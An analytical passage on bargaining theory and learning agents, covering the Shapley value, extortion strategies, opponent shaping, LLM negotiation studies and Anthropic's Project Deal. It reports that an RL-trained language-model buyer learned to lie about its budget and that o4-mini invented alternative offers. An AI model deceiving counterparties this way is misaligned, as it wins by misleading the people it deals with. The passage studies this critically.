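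The two results may be more similar than they look. The rule that best predicted total profits in Martin's main series, equal relative gains with flooded-market fallbacks, also favours the less efficient firm when we compare profits with those under competition. In the table above, it nearly doubles the high-cost firm's profit, from 36 to 70, and slightly lowers the other firm's. Martin and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which people played the quantity game. Players who could communicate colluded, and the less efficient firm again had a relative advantage.

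Calvano et al. observed this leverage by forcing one firm to cut its price for a single round. The other firm cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The original cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases.

These bargains affect consumers, who have no part in them. When Martin's equal firms cut output from 48 to about 40 units, their total profit rises by about 120. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, falls by about 350. The bargaining solutions count only the firms' payoffs, so a division can be efficient for the two firms even when consumers lose more than the firms gain.

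### Risk aversion and hidden fallbacks

An agent's share can also change when the fallbacks and the total stay the same. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Bargaining under Risk and Asymmetric Information*, Schmid, Belzner and colleagues (2020) had two agents divide a grid by walking over it. Each agent claimed the cells it stepped on. If one stepped on a cell the other had already claimed, the episode ended and both got −1.

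The agents learned the range of rewards that might follow each move, as well as the average. A risk-averse agent chose the move with the best average over its worst outcomes, and the experimenters could adjust how many of those outcomes it considered. After 120,000 episodes, agents tended to get a smaller share the more risk-averse they were and a larger share the more risk-averse their opponents were, as bargaining theory predicts. The more risk-averse agent could have claimed just as many cells, and both agents would have lost the same amount from a collision, so a smaller contribution or a worse fallback can't explain its smaller share.

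In a second game, a seller and a buyer had to agree on a price for an item of low or high quality. Only the seller could see the quality. A low-quality item was worth 0.1 to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer, and a high-quality item was worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. Trade therefore created a surplus of 0.2 in both cases, but a seller that did not trade kept the item, so its fallback was much better when the quality was high.

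The buyer might still refuse to pay more. Suppose half the items are of high quality and the buyer names a single price. A price of 0.4 would buy every item, and since the items are worth 0.45 to the buyer on average, the buyer would gain 0.05. A price of 0.1 would buy only the low-quality items, for a gain of 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. The buyer does better with the low price, so sellers of high-quality items keep them. Schmid and colleagues found that trained agents agreed less often when the two qualities were about equally common, and more often when the buyer put a higher value on high-quality items. A seller with a better fallback may therefore get no deal if the buyer can't see that fallback, even though a visible one would have raised the price.

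In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks to bargain over several issues at once, with both sides getting nothing if time ran out. Against opponents that based their concessions on the other side's behaviour, the networks sometimes obtained fairer results by making empty threats, which classical theory expects opponents to ignore.

### The core and the Shapley value

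Either party can block a two-party deal, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Their contributions are easier to study when there is a third party, which may be able to replace one of them.

Suppose player 1 can earn 1 unit by working with either player 2 or player 3. Players 2 and 3 earn nothing without player 1, and all three together still earn only 1. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University use a similar example, with one seller and two buyers who would each pay up to a dollar for the same item.

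One way to predict the division is to find the core, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cooperative Games* defines as the set of outcomes that no group can improve on for all its members by breaking away. If the division were (0.8, 0.2, 0), players 1 and 3 could leave together and take 0.9 and 0.1. Player 2 could respond by accepting less. Only (1, 0, 0) rules out every such move. Players 1 and 2 can earn 1 by themselves, so they must get at least 1 between them, which leaves nothing for player 3. The same reasoning for players 1 and 3 leaves nothing for player 2.

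The Shapley value instead gives each player the average amount by which its arrival raises the group's earnings, taken over every order in which the players could arrive one at a time.

| Order of arrival | Player who adds the 1 unit |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 |

Player 1 adds the unit in four of the six orders, and each of the other two players adds it in one, so the Shapley value is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

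Garrido-Merchán lists the four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together: the shares add up to what the whole group earns, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each. A researcher can measure what a group of trained agents earns without the others by replacing the others with a default policy and rerunning the simulation.

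In the three-player example, the core gives player 1 everything because it can set players 2 and 3 against each other, even though it needs one of them. If players 2 and 3 agreed to bargain as one, the two sides would need each other equally, and an even split would give (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). *A Bargaining Game with Coalition Formation* (Montero Garcia, 1998) models a seller and two buyers who can form such alliances before bargaining. In equilibrium, each pair is equally likely to form an alliance, and the players' expected payoffs match the Shapley value of a related game.

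The Shapley value reflects both leverage and contribution, so comparing it with the core does not separate the two. When A has a fallback of 4, B has a fallback of 0 and they can earn 10 together, A adds 4 if it arrives first and 10 if it arrives second, for an average of 7, while B adds 0 or 6, for an average of 3. The Nash solution gives the same division. A's Shapley value includes the 4 units it could earn alone, although A gives those up when it works with B.

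We could also measure each player's contribution by what the group would lose without it, but paying players this amount also has problems. In the three-player example it again gives (1, 0, 0), because players 2 and 3 can each replace the other. The payments can also total more than the group earns. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, three agents earn 14 together, but the group would lose 6 without one agent, 6 without another and 3 without the third, so the payments add up to 15.

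### Learners that form teams

Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020), in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the payoffs of trained agents with the Shapley value. Five agents each had a weight, typically around 6, and any team whose weights added up to at least 15 earned a fixed reward. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, they got their shares and the other agents got nothing. If any member refused, the game either moved to another round or ended with no reward for anyone.

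The reward didn't depend on which team formed, so extra weight mattered only if it made more winning teams possible. Bachrach and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties form a majority, so the Shapley value gives each party a third, and the small party could demand far more than 2 percent of the budget. The core is empty because, under any division, some pair of parties could exclude the third and both do better.

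After 500,000 training games, the agents' average payoffs were close to their Shapley values. The fit was worse when power was very unequal: strong agents still got more than weak ones, but payoffs were more equal than the Shapley values. Payoffs fit the Shapley values better in a second set of games, where the weights varied less. This better fit is weaker support than it seems, because when all five agents have similar power, predicting one fifth for each would also be accurate.

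Bachrach and colleagues investigated why the agents' payoffs were more equal than their Shapley values. A small network learned to calculate Shapley values when trained directly on the answers, so the task was within the agents' capacity. Telling the negotiating agents everyone's Shapley value did not remove the gap between those values and their payoffs. The researchers suspect that the agents either fail to find strong strategies or settle on different outcomes because they are all learning at once.

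Rational play doesn't obviously explain this result. Bachrach and colleagues could calculate an equilibrium for a version with a fixed number of rounds. In their example, two agents have weights of 0.4, three have weights of 0.2, and a team needs a total weight of 1. The Shapley value gives each strong agent 30 percent of the reward, while the ten-round equilibrium gives each about 31.5 percent, so equilibrium play is slightly less equal than the Shapley value, at least in this example.

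A second environment put the agents on a grid, where they had to walk to a coloured patch to join a team and state the share they wanted. Payoffs again tracked the Shapley value. Bachrach and colleagues then started the heaviest agent farther from the patches, up to 10 squares from the nearest one. Its share fell significantly because the others had time to form a team before it arrived. Its weight and its value to any team it could join had not changed, so the lower payoff came entirely from its position.

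Close agreement between agents' payoffs and their Shapley values doesn't show that learners reward contribution. In these games an agent's Shapley value depends on how often a team would fail without it, and an agent that can make a team fail can also hold out for a larger share. Bachrach and colleagues describe the Shapley value as a measure of both negotiating power and a fair share, and their experiment can't separate the two.

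### Equal rewards for unequal agents

Designers sometimes try to prevent unequal results by adding a penalty for inequality to each agent's reward. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on agents in unequal positions. Inequity aversion subtracts one amount from an agent's reward for every unit by which it is behind the others and another for every unit by which it is ahead. The second method sets a target balance between the agent's own reward and the average reward of the others.

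The agents in these experiments face social dilemmas, in which each agent can gain by behaving in ways that leave the group worse off. They don't negotiate, and there is no explicit disagreement point. In one game, Harvest, ten agents collect apples that grow back only if some are left nearby. Agents can also zap each other with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps. Demir and colleagues gave five agents 1.5 points per apple and the other five 0.5.

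Agents with no penalty for inequality overharvested, and the low-reward agents used the zapping beam more often than the high-reward ones. With inequity aversion, low-reward agents received large penalties because they fell behind even when they behaved exactly like the others, and they learned to stop moving altogether. The high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Under the second method, both groups used the beam about equally often, but the low-reward agents aimed at the high-reward ones. Temporarily removing a high-reward agent narrowed the gap in rewards.

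Demir and colleagues argue that these methods count a difference in position as a difference in behaviour. In their example, two prisoners can stay silent or betray each other, and the second always gets five extra years because of an earlier conviction. If both stay silent, they serve 1 and 6 years. If only the second betrays, the first serves 3 years and the second serves 5. The second prisoner would look like the victim to anyone comparing the sentences, despite having betrayed the first.

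Demir and colleagues solve this by comparing each agent's reward with the range of rewards that agent has had so far. The lowest reward scores 0 and the highest scores 1, and the penalty depends on the differences between agents' scores. The two silent prisoners would both score 0.67. After the betrayal, the first would score 0 and the second 1. Demir and colleagues also let designers give a stronger incentive to cooperate to agents with more influence on the environment, and had agents share information only with those they could see.

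With these changes, both kinds of agent cooperated in Harvest, and the low-reward agents no longer singled out the high-reward ones. In a two-player coin-collecting game, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour. Agents without a fairness term took every coin they could, and the penalties for taking each other's coins reduced their average return to about zero.

Equal reward would give both agents the same number of points, whereas fair reward, as Demir and colleagues define it, puts each agent at the same place in its own range, much as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its possible gain. Fair reward encourages cooperation better, but it leaves the original difference in place. The prisoner with the earlier conviction still serves five more years, and the low-reward agents still get a third as much per apple. The ranges also depend on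 what has happened so far. An agent that others have always treated badly will have a low maximum, so it can score 1 while it is still doing badly.

Two of the experiments changed what agents could do but not how many points each item was worth. In one version of Harvest, five agents had a wider beam. A wider beam doesn't produce apples, so their only advantage was leverage. Standard inequity aversion raised everyone's returns but widened the gap between the two groups, and the modified version removed the gap. In the coin game, one agent had a special ability. Whenever it took one of its partner's coins, only coins of its own colour appeared for the next 25 steps. Without any fairness term, its partner collected most of these coins, and the agent with the ability ended up with less.

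### Changing the fallback directly

Few experiments with reinforcement learners seem to change only an agent's fallback. LaCroix and O'Connor changed fallbacks directly, but their simulated agents were best-response learners. Martin and colleagues changed the fallbacks and the joint profit together. Recent work on negotiating language models mostly varies other things. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) varies how patient the two sides of a supply contract are and tells them that they get zero if they fail to agree. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models on several tasks and keeps each task's existing payoff for walking away.

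Scoring these negotiators by their share of the surplus can also hide the effect of a fallback. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains a buyer with this share as its reward. The buyer scores 0 if it pays its whole budget and 1 if it pushes the price down to the seller's cost. Suppose the budget is 100, the seller's cost is 40 and they agree on 70, so the buyer scores 0.5. If the seller's cost were 60 and they agreed on 80, the buyer would still score 0.5, even though the seller's better fallback had raised the price by 10.

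*Who Should Know What?* (2026) varies who speaks first in a bargaining experiment and what each side knows. Every completed trade creates the same total gain, so a larger share can't reflect a larger contribution. When the two sides could exchange only two messages, sellers run by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that spoke first took 68.8 percent of the gain with rough information and 97.3 percent with full information. Sellers that spoke second took 27.4 percent with rough information and 0.4 percent with full information.

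A two-message exchange is close to a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and full information lets the first speaker work out the least the other side would accept. So the same model in the same role can get almost everything or almost nothing, depending on who speaks first. The effect of full information varied between models, so these figures may not hold for other negotiators.

A strong position doesn't guarantee a large share either. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) has a seller bargain with several buyers, a position much like player 1's in the three-player example. Before reinforcement learning, the model acting as seller took only 19 percent of the surplus on the deals it completed. After training, it took 77 percent in the same kind of market, while closing deals about as often.

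## Agents that gain by learning or negotiating better

In the multi-buyer market, the seller's position was as strong before training as after it, so the increase in its share must have come from skill. Skill and position can produce the same price. Suppose a seller will accept anything above 10 and a buyer will pay up to 30. The surplus is 20, and an even split gives a price of 20. A more skilful seller might get 24, which is 14 of the 20 units of surplus (a weight of 0.7 in the weighted Nash solution), without changing what either side would get if the talks failed. If the seller instead had a fallback of 18, the surplus would be 12, and an even split would also give a price of 24.

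*PieArena* (2026), a ranking of language models as negotiators, formally distinguishes bargaining position from skill. It defines a worthwhile deal as one that beats every party's best alternative and contains none of their deal-breakers. Changing a party's position changes which deals are worthwhile, while skill affects which of those deals the parties choose. An experimenter can therefore measure skill by keeping both sides' limits fixed and swapping the negotiators.

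An agent can gain simply by spotting a pattern in its opponent's behavior. Chang's neural networks, for example, learned to exploit opponents that conceded on a fixed timetable. A more ambitious agent can try to change how its opponent behaves.

### Extortion in a repeated game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If we treat mutual defection as the disagreement point, d = (1, 1) and the Nash solution is (3, 3).

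*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that a simple strategy can force an unfair division of the gains in this game, which researchers had long assumed was impossible. A player using a "zero-determinant" strategy, named for a determinant that equals zero in the proof, can impose a fixed linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In the extortionate versions, that player's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is always a chosen multiple of the other player's gain.

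To make its gain three times B's, A can cooperate with these probabilities:

| What happened last round | Chance that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only A cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only B cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average and defects in the other 4. A's average payoff is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 3.73, and B's is (7 × 3) / 11 = 1.91. B does worse if it cooperates less:

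| How often B cooperates | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

A learner that adjusts its behaviour to raise its reward therefore tends to drift towards full cooperation, which gives A even more. Press and Dyson simulated such a learner against an extortioner that demanded five times the learner's gain. In all ten runs they show, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 and the learner ended with 1.59.

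A gets the larger share because its strategy is fixed and B's is not, much like the house buyer in Schelling's example who binds himself to a low price. A has no better fallback than B, since both get 1 if cooperation breaks down, and A would lose more from a breakdown, 2.73 compared with B's 0.91.

Press and Dyson point out that if B understands what A is doing and thinks A might change its strategy, B faces an ultimatum, which it can refuse in the hope of a better offer. If A has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to B, refusing only lowers B's payoff. Experiments with people fit this reasoning fairly well. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and the players knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and over half of the extortioners ended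 with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. In other experiments, people held back their cooperation out of concern for fairness, although this reduced their own earnings.

### Steering a partner that learns

Press and Dyson worked out their strategies with algebra. A learning agent can also discover extortion for itself if its training rewards it for how it affects its partner's learning, an approach called opponent shaping.

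An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. After each episode, it shifts towards whatever would have earned more reward against the partner's latest behaviour. A shaper instead learns how its own behaviour affects the partner's next update. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), did this by calculating the partner's next learning step. It required knowing the partner's learning rule and accounted for only the near future.

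Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed both limits by treating the whole learning process as a second, slower game. In each move of the slower game, the shaper picks a policy and plays it for an entire episode of the original game, after which the partner updates its own policy. Training adjusts the shaper's choices to increase its total reward over 100 of the partner's updates. A policy that loses reward now can therefore be worthwhile if it makes the partner easier to exploit later.

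Lu and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 they would get from constant defection. Against an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged −0.51 and its partner −2.14. The shaper began by copying its partner's last move, which taught the partner to cooperate. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, while the partner kept adapting to the policy it had just faced.

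The partner ended up below its fallback of −2, which it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. This was possible because it learned slowly. When Lu and colleagues let the partner see the shaper's next policy and find the best reply to it, the shaper instead learned a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports a similar result with Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. The ordinary learner updated after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes. They played a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector. Two ordinary learners got 1 each, but when a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper got 3.96 and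 the learner got 0.10.

None of these exploitative divisions is payoff-stable. The partner that gets 0.10 could get at least 1 by defecting. In Press and Dyson's case, the extortioner itself could gain, because it could raise its payoff from 3.73 to 5 by always defecting against a partner that always cooperates. Its only reason not to is that a learning partner would respond.

Shaping can also determine which payoff-stable division the agents reach. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this with the game of chicken. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −5. Like the demand game, chicken has two unequal equilibria, each favouring a different side. Pairs of ordinary learners reached one or the other and averaged 2 each across runs. A shaper stopped swerving early in training and its partner learned to swerve, so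 the shaper got 2.98 and the partner got 1.01.

In the experiment, ordinary learners' results also depended heavily on starting habits. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave an ordinary learner extra information about past moves, it got the better side in 80 percent of runs. After they relabeled the partner's moves, which made the partner more likely to go straight at the start, the better-informed learner got the worse side every time. But the shaper came out ahead against partners with three different starting habits.

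Shaping can benefit both agents rather than exploit one of them. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Ninety percent of ordinary pairs settled for hares, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaper, both agents got about 3.96.

### When both sides shape

Two fixed extortioners do badly against each other. If A's gain must be three times B's and B's gain must be three times A's, both gains must be zero, so each gets only the mutual-defection payoff. The result can be far worse in chicken. In Lu and colleagues' version, a crash gives each driver −100, and two LOLA agents averaged −85.96. Each assumed the other was an ordinary learner and kept going straight to make it swerve.

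Agents that are still learning may do better. Two of Lu and colleagues' shapers averaged −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma, almost exactly the payoff for mutual cooperation. The researchers got this result by first training the shapers against ordinary learners and then gradually pairing them with each other more often.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied why this happens. The researchers first trained an agent against many simple strategies, and it learned to work out which strategy it was facing and adapt within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it, which learned to extort the first, taking a larger share of the reward. When they trained two extortioners against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating.

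The agents cooperated when they played half their games against another learner and half against random simple strategies, and had to work out which kind of partner they had. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple strategies or told the agents who they were facing, the agents learned to defect. The game was symmetric, with equal payoffs for mutual cooperation, so these results don't show that mutual shaping would produce an equal division between agents with different fallbacks.

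An agent can also resist extortion without extorting anyone. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) identifies "unbending" strategies, against which an extortioner does best by offering an even split. In Press and Dyson's game, for example, B can adopt a strategy that always leaves B's average payoff twice as far below 3 as A's. Both get 3 if A asks for no more than an equal gain, but if A insists on three times B's gain, A gets 2.2 and B gets 1.4. If A were still learning, it would find that its own payoff falls when it demands a larger share.

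As long as A keeps extorting, B earns less by resisting than the 1.91 it would get by giving in. An unbending strategy therefore helps B only if A will still adapt.

### Language models that learn to haggle

Real negotiators can also influence each other through language. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* isolates skill well because the training changed only the buyer. The seller model, its cost limits and the test products stayed the same. The buyer, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, increased its share of the surplus on completed deals from 24 to 84 percent. If the limits were 10 and 30, as in the opening example, the price would fall from about 25.2 to 13.2. The buyer also completed 92 percent of possible deals, up from 73 percent.

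The buyer's progress was uneven. It first learned to open with very low offers, which the seller began to refuse, so fewer deals closed. It then raised its opening offers. Later in training it lowered them again, but this time it kept the seller negotiating and closed about 90 percent of deals.

In one test, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and agreed to pay the full $56 on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $30, falsely told the seller it could go no higher, and got the product for $30, which was $26 below its budget. The reward depended only on the price, the budget and the required format, so it didn't penalize lying.

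The buyer negotiated well partly by misrepresenting its position. Its real limit stayed the same, but a seller who believed the claim would expect the talks to end if it asked for more than $30. A negotiator can get a similar advantage by inventing an alternative offer. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Rationalis?* that OpenAI's o4-mini invented one in 7 percent of negotiations over a house, compared with 3 percent for people.

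Tougher bargaining can also destroy surplus. Against a stronger seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as buyer. But the trained buyer closed only 75 percent of deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91 percent.

It is less clear whether more capable models generally bargain better. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) paired different models as buyers and sellers and found that larger models negotiated better, and that the choice of seller affected the outcome more than the choice of buyer. The results of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, however, suggest that general ability is distinct from skill at claiming surplus. As a buyer in the high-surplus setting, the small GPT-4o-mini had an expected profit of $2,782, compared with $2,059 for the more advanced GPT-5.2, even though GPT-4o-mini failed to reach a deal 15 percent of the time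 and made irrational deals 12 percent of the time.

Shah and colleagues also varied the two sides' positions. In their house sale, the seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. They changed the prompts to give one side a stronger or weaker alternative and a different amount of time pressure. These are the median prices, in thousands of dollars, when the prompts also described the house and its neighbourhood:

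| Model on both sides | Stronger seller | Stronger buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 230.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 |

Bargaining theory predicts a higher price when the seller is stronger. The price rose only with GPT-4.1-mini, and with o4-mini it fell by almost the whole width of the range. The models were small and are now old, and the study changed alternatives and time pressure together, so it provides little evidence about how current models respond to alternatives alone. It does show that a negotiator may need some skill to benefit from a good position.

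### Project Deal

The clearest test of unequal negotiators trading real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Its Claude models interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The employees' agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the employees.

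Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic could compare how the two models did with the same item because the same people offered the same belongings in every market.

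On average, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for an item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices sellers got once Anthropic accounted for asking prices. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Buyers who gave it didn't pay significantly less either.

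The participants hardly noticed the difference between models. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), where 4 means balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The agents in Project Deal didn't learn from their deals, so the project shows that more skilled agents have an advantage, but it doesn't show a norm forming. If they had kept learning, the Haiku agents might have come to expect worse terms or learned to hold out for better ones.

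Anthropic notes that Opus may also have got better prices by finding better opportunities, since the agents chose whom to trade with. For example, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid up the price, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. A seller with several bidders has a better alternative to any one of them, so a skilled agent in an open market can improve its own bargaining position.

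### Is skill a better claim than a fallback?

One reason to think so is that haggling doesn't change the other side's alternatives. However skilful the seller is, the buyer in the opening example can refuse any price above 30 and gains from any price below it. By contrast, A improved its relative position through sabotage, which made the other side's fallback worse. Skill can also create surplus. Opus's users completed more deals, and the trained Qwen buyer reached agreements that its untrained version missed. People often have more control over their skill than over their alternatives, since someone who bargains badly can practise or hire a better agent, while a worker can't simply decide to have a second job offer.

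On the other hand, an agent with a real fallback gives it up by making a deal. A seller who turns down 18 from someone else would be worse off accepting 15, and can reasonably ask the buyer to make up the difference. A skilful seller with no other offer gives up nothing by accepting 15. The ruby is the same at $65 as at $35, so the buyer's extra $30 doesn't pay for a better product. Nash's symmetry axiom, read as a requirement of fairness, also rules out a reward for negotiating better.

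If better agents cost more, people with more money will get better deals, and Anthropic asks whether this could compound existing inequalities. People who lose out this way may not realise it, as the survey suggests, and so have no reason to complain or switch agents.

The argument from sacrifice shows why the seller with another offer should get at least 18, but not why the price should be 24. Above that minimum, a good fallback and a talent for haggling are both only ways to get a larger share. An agent skilled at finding worthwhile trades has a stronger claim to a larger share, because that skill adds to what the parties can divide.

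The methods an agent uses also matter. One defence of a skilful bargain is that both sides gained and were free to refuse. This defence works well for an honest haggler, but less well for a buyer that lies about its budget, because the seller agrees under a false belief. It fails for the shaper in the prisoner's dilemma, whose partner got 0.10 when it could have had at least 1 by refusing to cooperate.

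## Whether a stable division is thereby a fair one

The defence that both sides gained and were free to refuse can also be made for the norms that agents learn. If A and B keep dividing 10 units as 6 and 4, and neither can do better by changing its demand, it is tempting to conclude that the division is fair. The reasoning goes like this:

1. No agent gains by departing from the division.
2. Each agent gets at least its fallback.
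3. A division that everyone has reason to keep is justified to everyone.
4. So the division is fair.

The first two premises are about payoffs, and we can check them by calculation. The third turns them into a claim about justification.

### Too many stable divisions

Suppose A's fallback is 3 and B's is 0. The first two premises then hold for 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6, so if the argument shows that one of these divisions is fair, it shows that all three are. That is a contradiction if a fair share is what someone is owed, because B can't be owed both 4 and 6 of the same 10 units. If "fair" only means acceptable, as driving on the left and driving on the right are both acceptable, the contradiction disappears, but then the argument doesn't help B decide whether demanding 5 would be reasonable.

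Repetition makes the problem worse, because if a game repeats indefinitely and the players care enough about the future, any outcome that both prefer to no cooperation can be an equilibrium. Binmore (2006) relies on this result, called the folk theorem, in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*. Even the extortioner's split of 3.73 and 1.91 from the previous section would be stable if both players followed a fixed schedule of moves that gave them those average payoffs and responded to any departure by defecting permanently.

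Some outcomes that satisfy the first two premises are bad for everyone, such as the failed deal when A and B both demand all 10 units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* makes a similar point with the stag hunt, where a whole population can settle for hunting hares. Adding a premise that the division must be efficient would exclude both the failed deal and hunting hares, but 6–4, 5–5 and 4–6 would all remain.

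### Reasons to comply and reasons to endorse

If the norm is 6–4, B has a good reason to demand 4, because demanding 5 would leave it with nothing. But B has this reason only because A demands 6, and if A demanded 5, B would have an equally good reason to demand 5. B's reason to comply therefore depends on A's behaviour and both fallbacks, and B may have no reason to endorse any of them.

A norm can create the bad alternatives that make people comply with it, as in Kamp and Fish's hiring market. The low-paid candidates there have a reason to accept firms' offers, but that reason doesn't justify the expectations that make the offers so low.

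Even so, an existing norm can affect what is fair. In a comment printed with Binmore's lecture *The Origins of Fair Play* (2007), the economist Robert Sugden describes drivers at a crossroads who let whoever arrives first go first. He follows the rule because he expects other drivers to follow it, and he thinks it is unfair when someone pushes in. He doesn't think we need an imaginary contract to explain this feeling. Each driver relies on the rule, and a driver who breaks it harms the others.

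This is a good reason to think that breaking a norm can be unfair, but it applies equally to every norm that people rely on. Under 6–4, A can resent a B that demands 5, since A loses 3 units when the deal fails. Under 4–6, B can resent an A that demands 5, since B loses all 6 of its units. We can't infer from either complaint that the norm divides the units fairly.

### Binmore's theory of fairness

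Binmore agrees that stability leaves many possibilities open. Groups need a way to settle on one equilibrium without constant fighting, and he thinks fairness evolved to provide one. His examples are mostly small, such as who goes through a door first or how much of a popular dish each guest takes. A fairness norm works only if it picks an equilibrium, since otherwise somebody would gain by ignoring it. He therefore sees fairness as a way of balancing power that can't replace it.

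Binmore thinks people choose between equilibria using a rough version of the original position, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls used this to work out what justice requires, but Binmore thinks it describes a habit that began with sharing food. A hunter who may come home with nothing tomorrow has a reason to agree today that the lucky will feed the unlucky. Vampire bats, which die after a few nights without blood, similarly feed unrelated roostmates that have fed them before. Binmore suggests that once our ancestors could imagine being unlucky, it was a small step to imagine being someone else. As evidence, he points out that the pure hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century, from Greenland to the Kalahari, all shared food very equally and had no bosses.

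What people would agree to in the original position depends on whether anyone can enforce the agreement. With an outside enforcer, Binmore argues, they would maximise a weighted total of everyone's payoffs. Without one, a person who ends up in a bad role can demand that the whole exercise start again. The result is then a weighted version of the egalitarian solution, in which

A's gain / A's weight = B's gain / B's weight.

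The weights, which Binmore calls social indices, come from culture and reflect how much a society thinks each person's gains should count. Suppose d = (4, 0), so the surplus is 6, and custom gives A twice B's weight. A then gains 4 and B gains 2, for a division of (8, 2). Binmore argues that social evolution will gradually change the weights until the fair division matches the Nash solution, which here is (7, 3) and requires equal weights. A then loses the extra share it got from custom, because its bargaining position didn't support that share, but keeps the whole advantage of its better fallback. If A's fallback later fell to 0, the fair division would become (5, 5).

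If Binmore is right, people will eventually see a division that reflects bargaining power as fair. Young's result about the demand game gives this some support, although the simulations by Axtell and colleagues suggest that the long-run outcome may take too long to arrive for anyone to observe it. Sugden doubts that conventions generally follow bargaining theory. He thinks the rule at the crossroads spread because it is easy to learn and to apply elsewhere.

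Binmore claims no moral authority for his theory and thinks nobody else has any either. If someone objects that 7–3 is unfair to B, Binmore would treat this as a wish for a different society, which the objector can pursue with others who share it. He warns that reforms fail when people find them unfair by the standards they already have, and asks what anyone would have gained by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times.

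That example also shows why the view is hard to accept. Even if no campaign against slavery could have succeeded then, that wouldn't make slavery fair. Slaves had a strong reason to obey if their masters would punish them for refusing, but they had no reason to endorse the arrangement. Binmore can reply that his theory only explains what people call fair. But then it supports only the conclusion that people will probably come to think a stable division is fair, not that it is fair.

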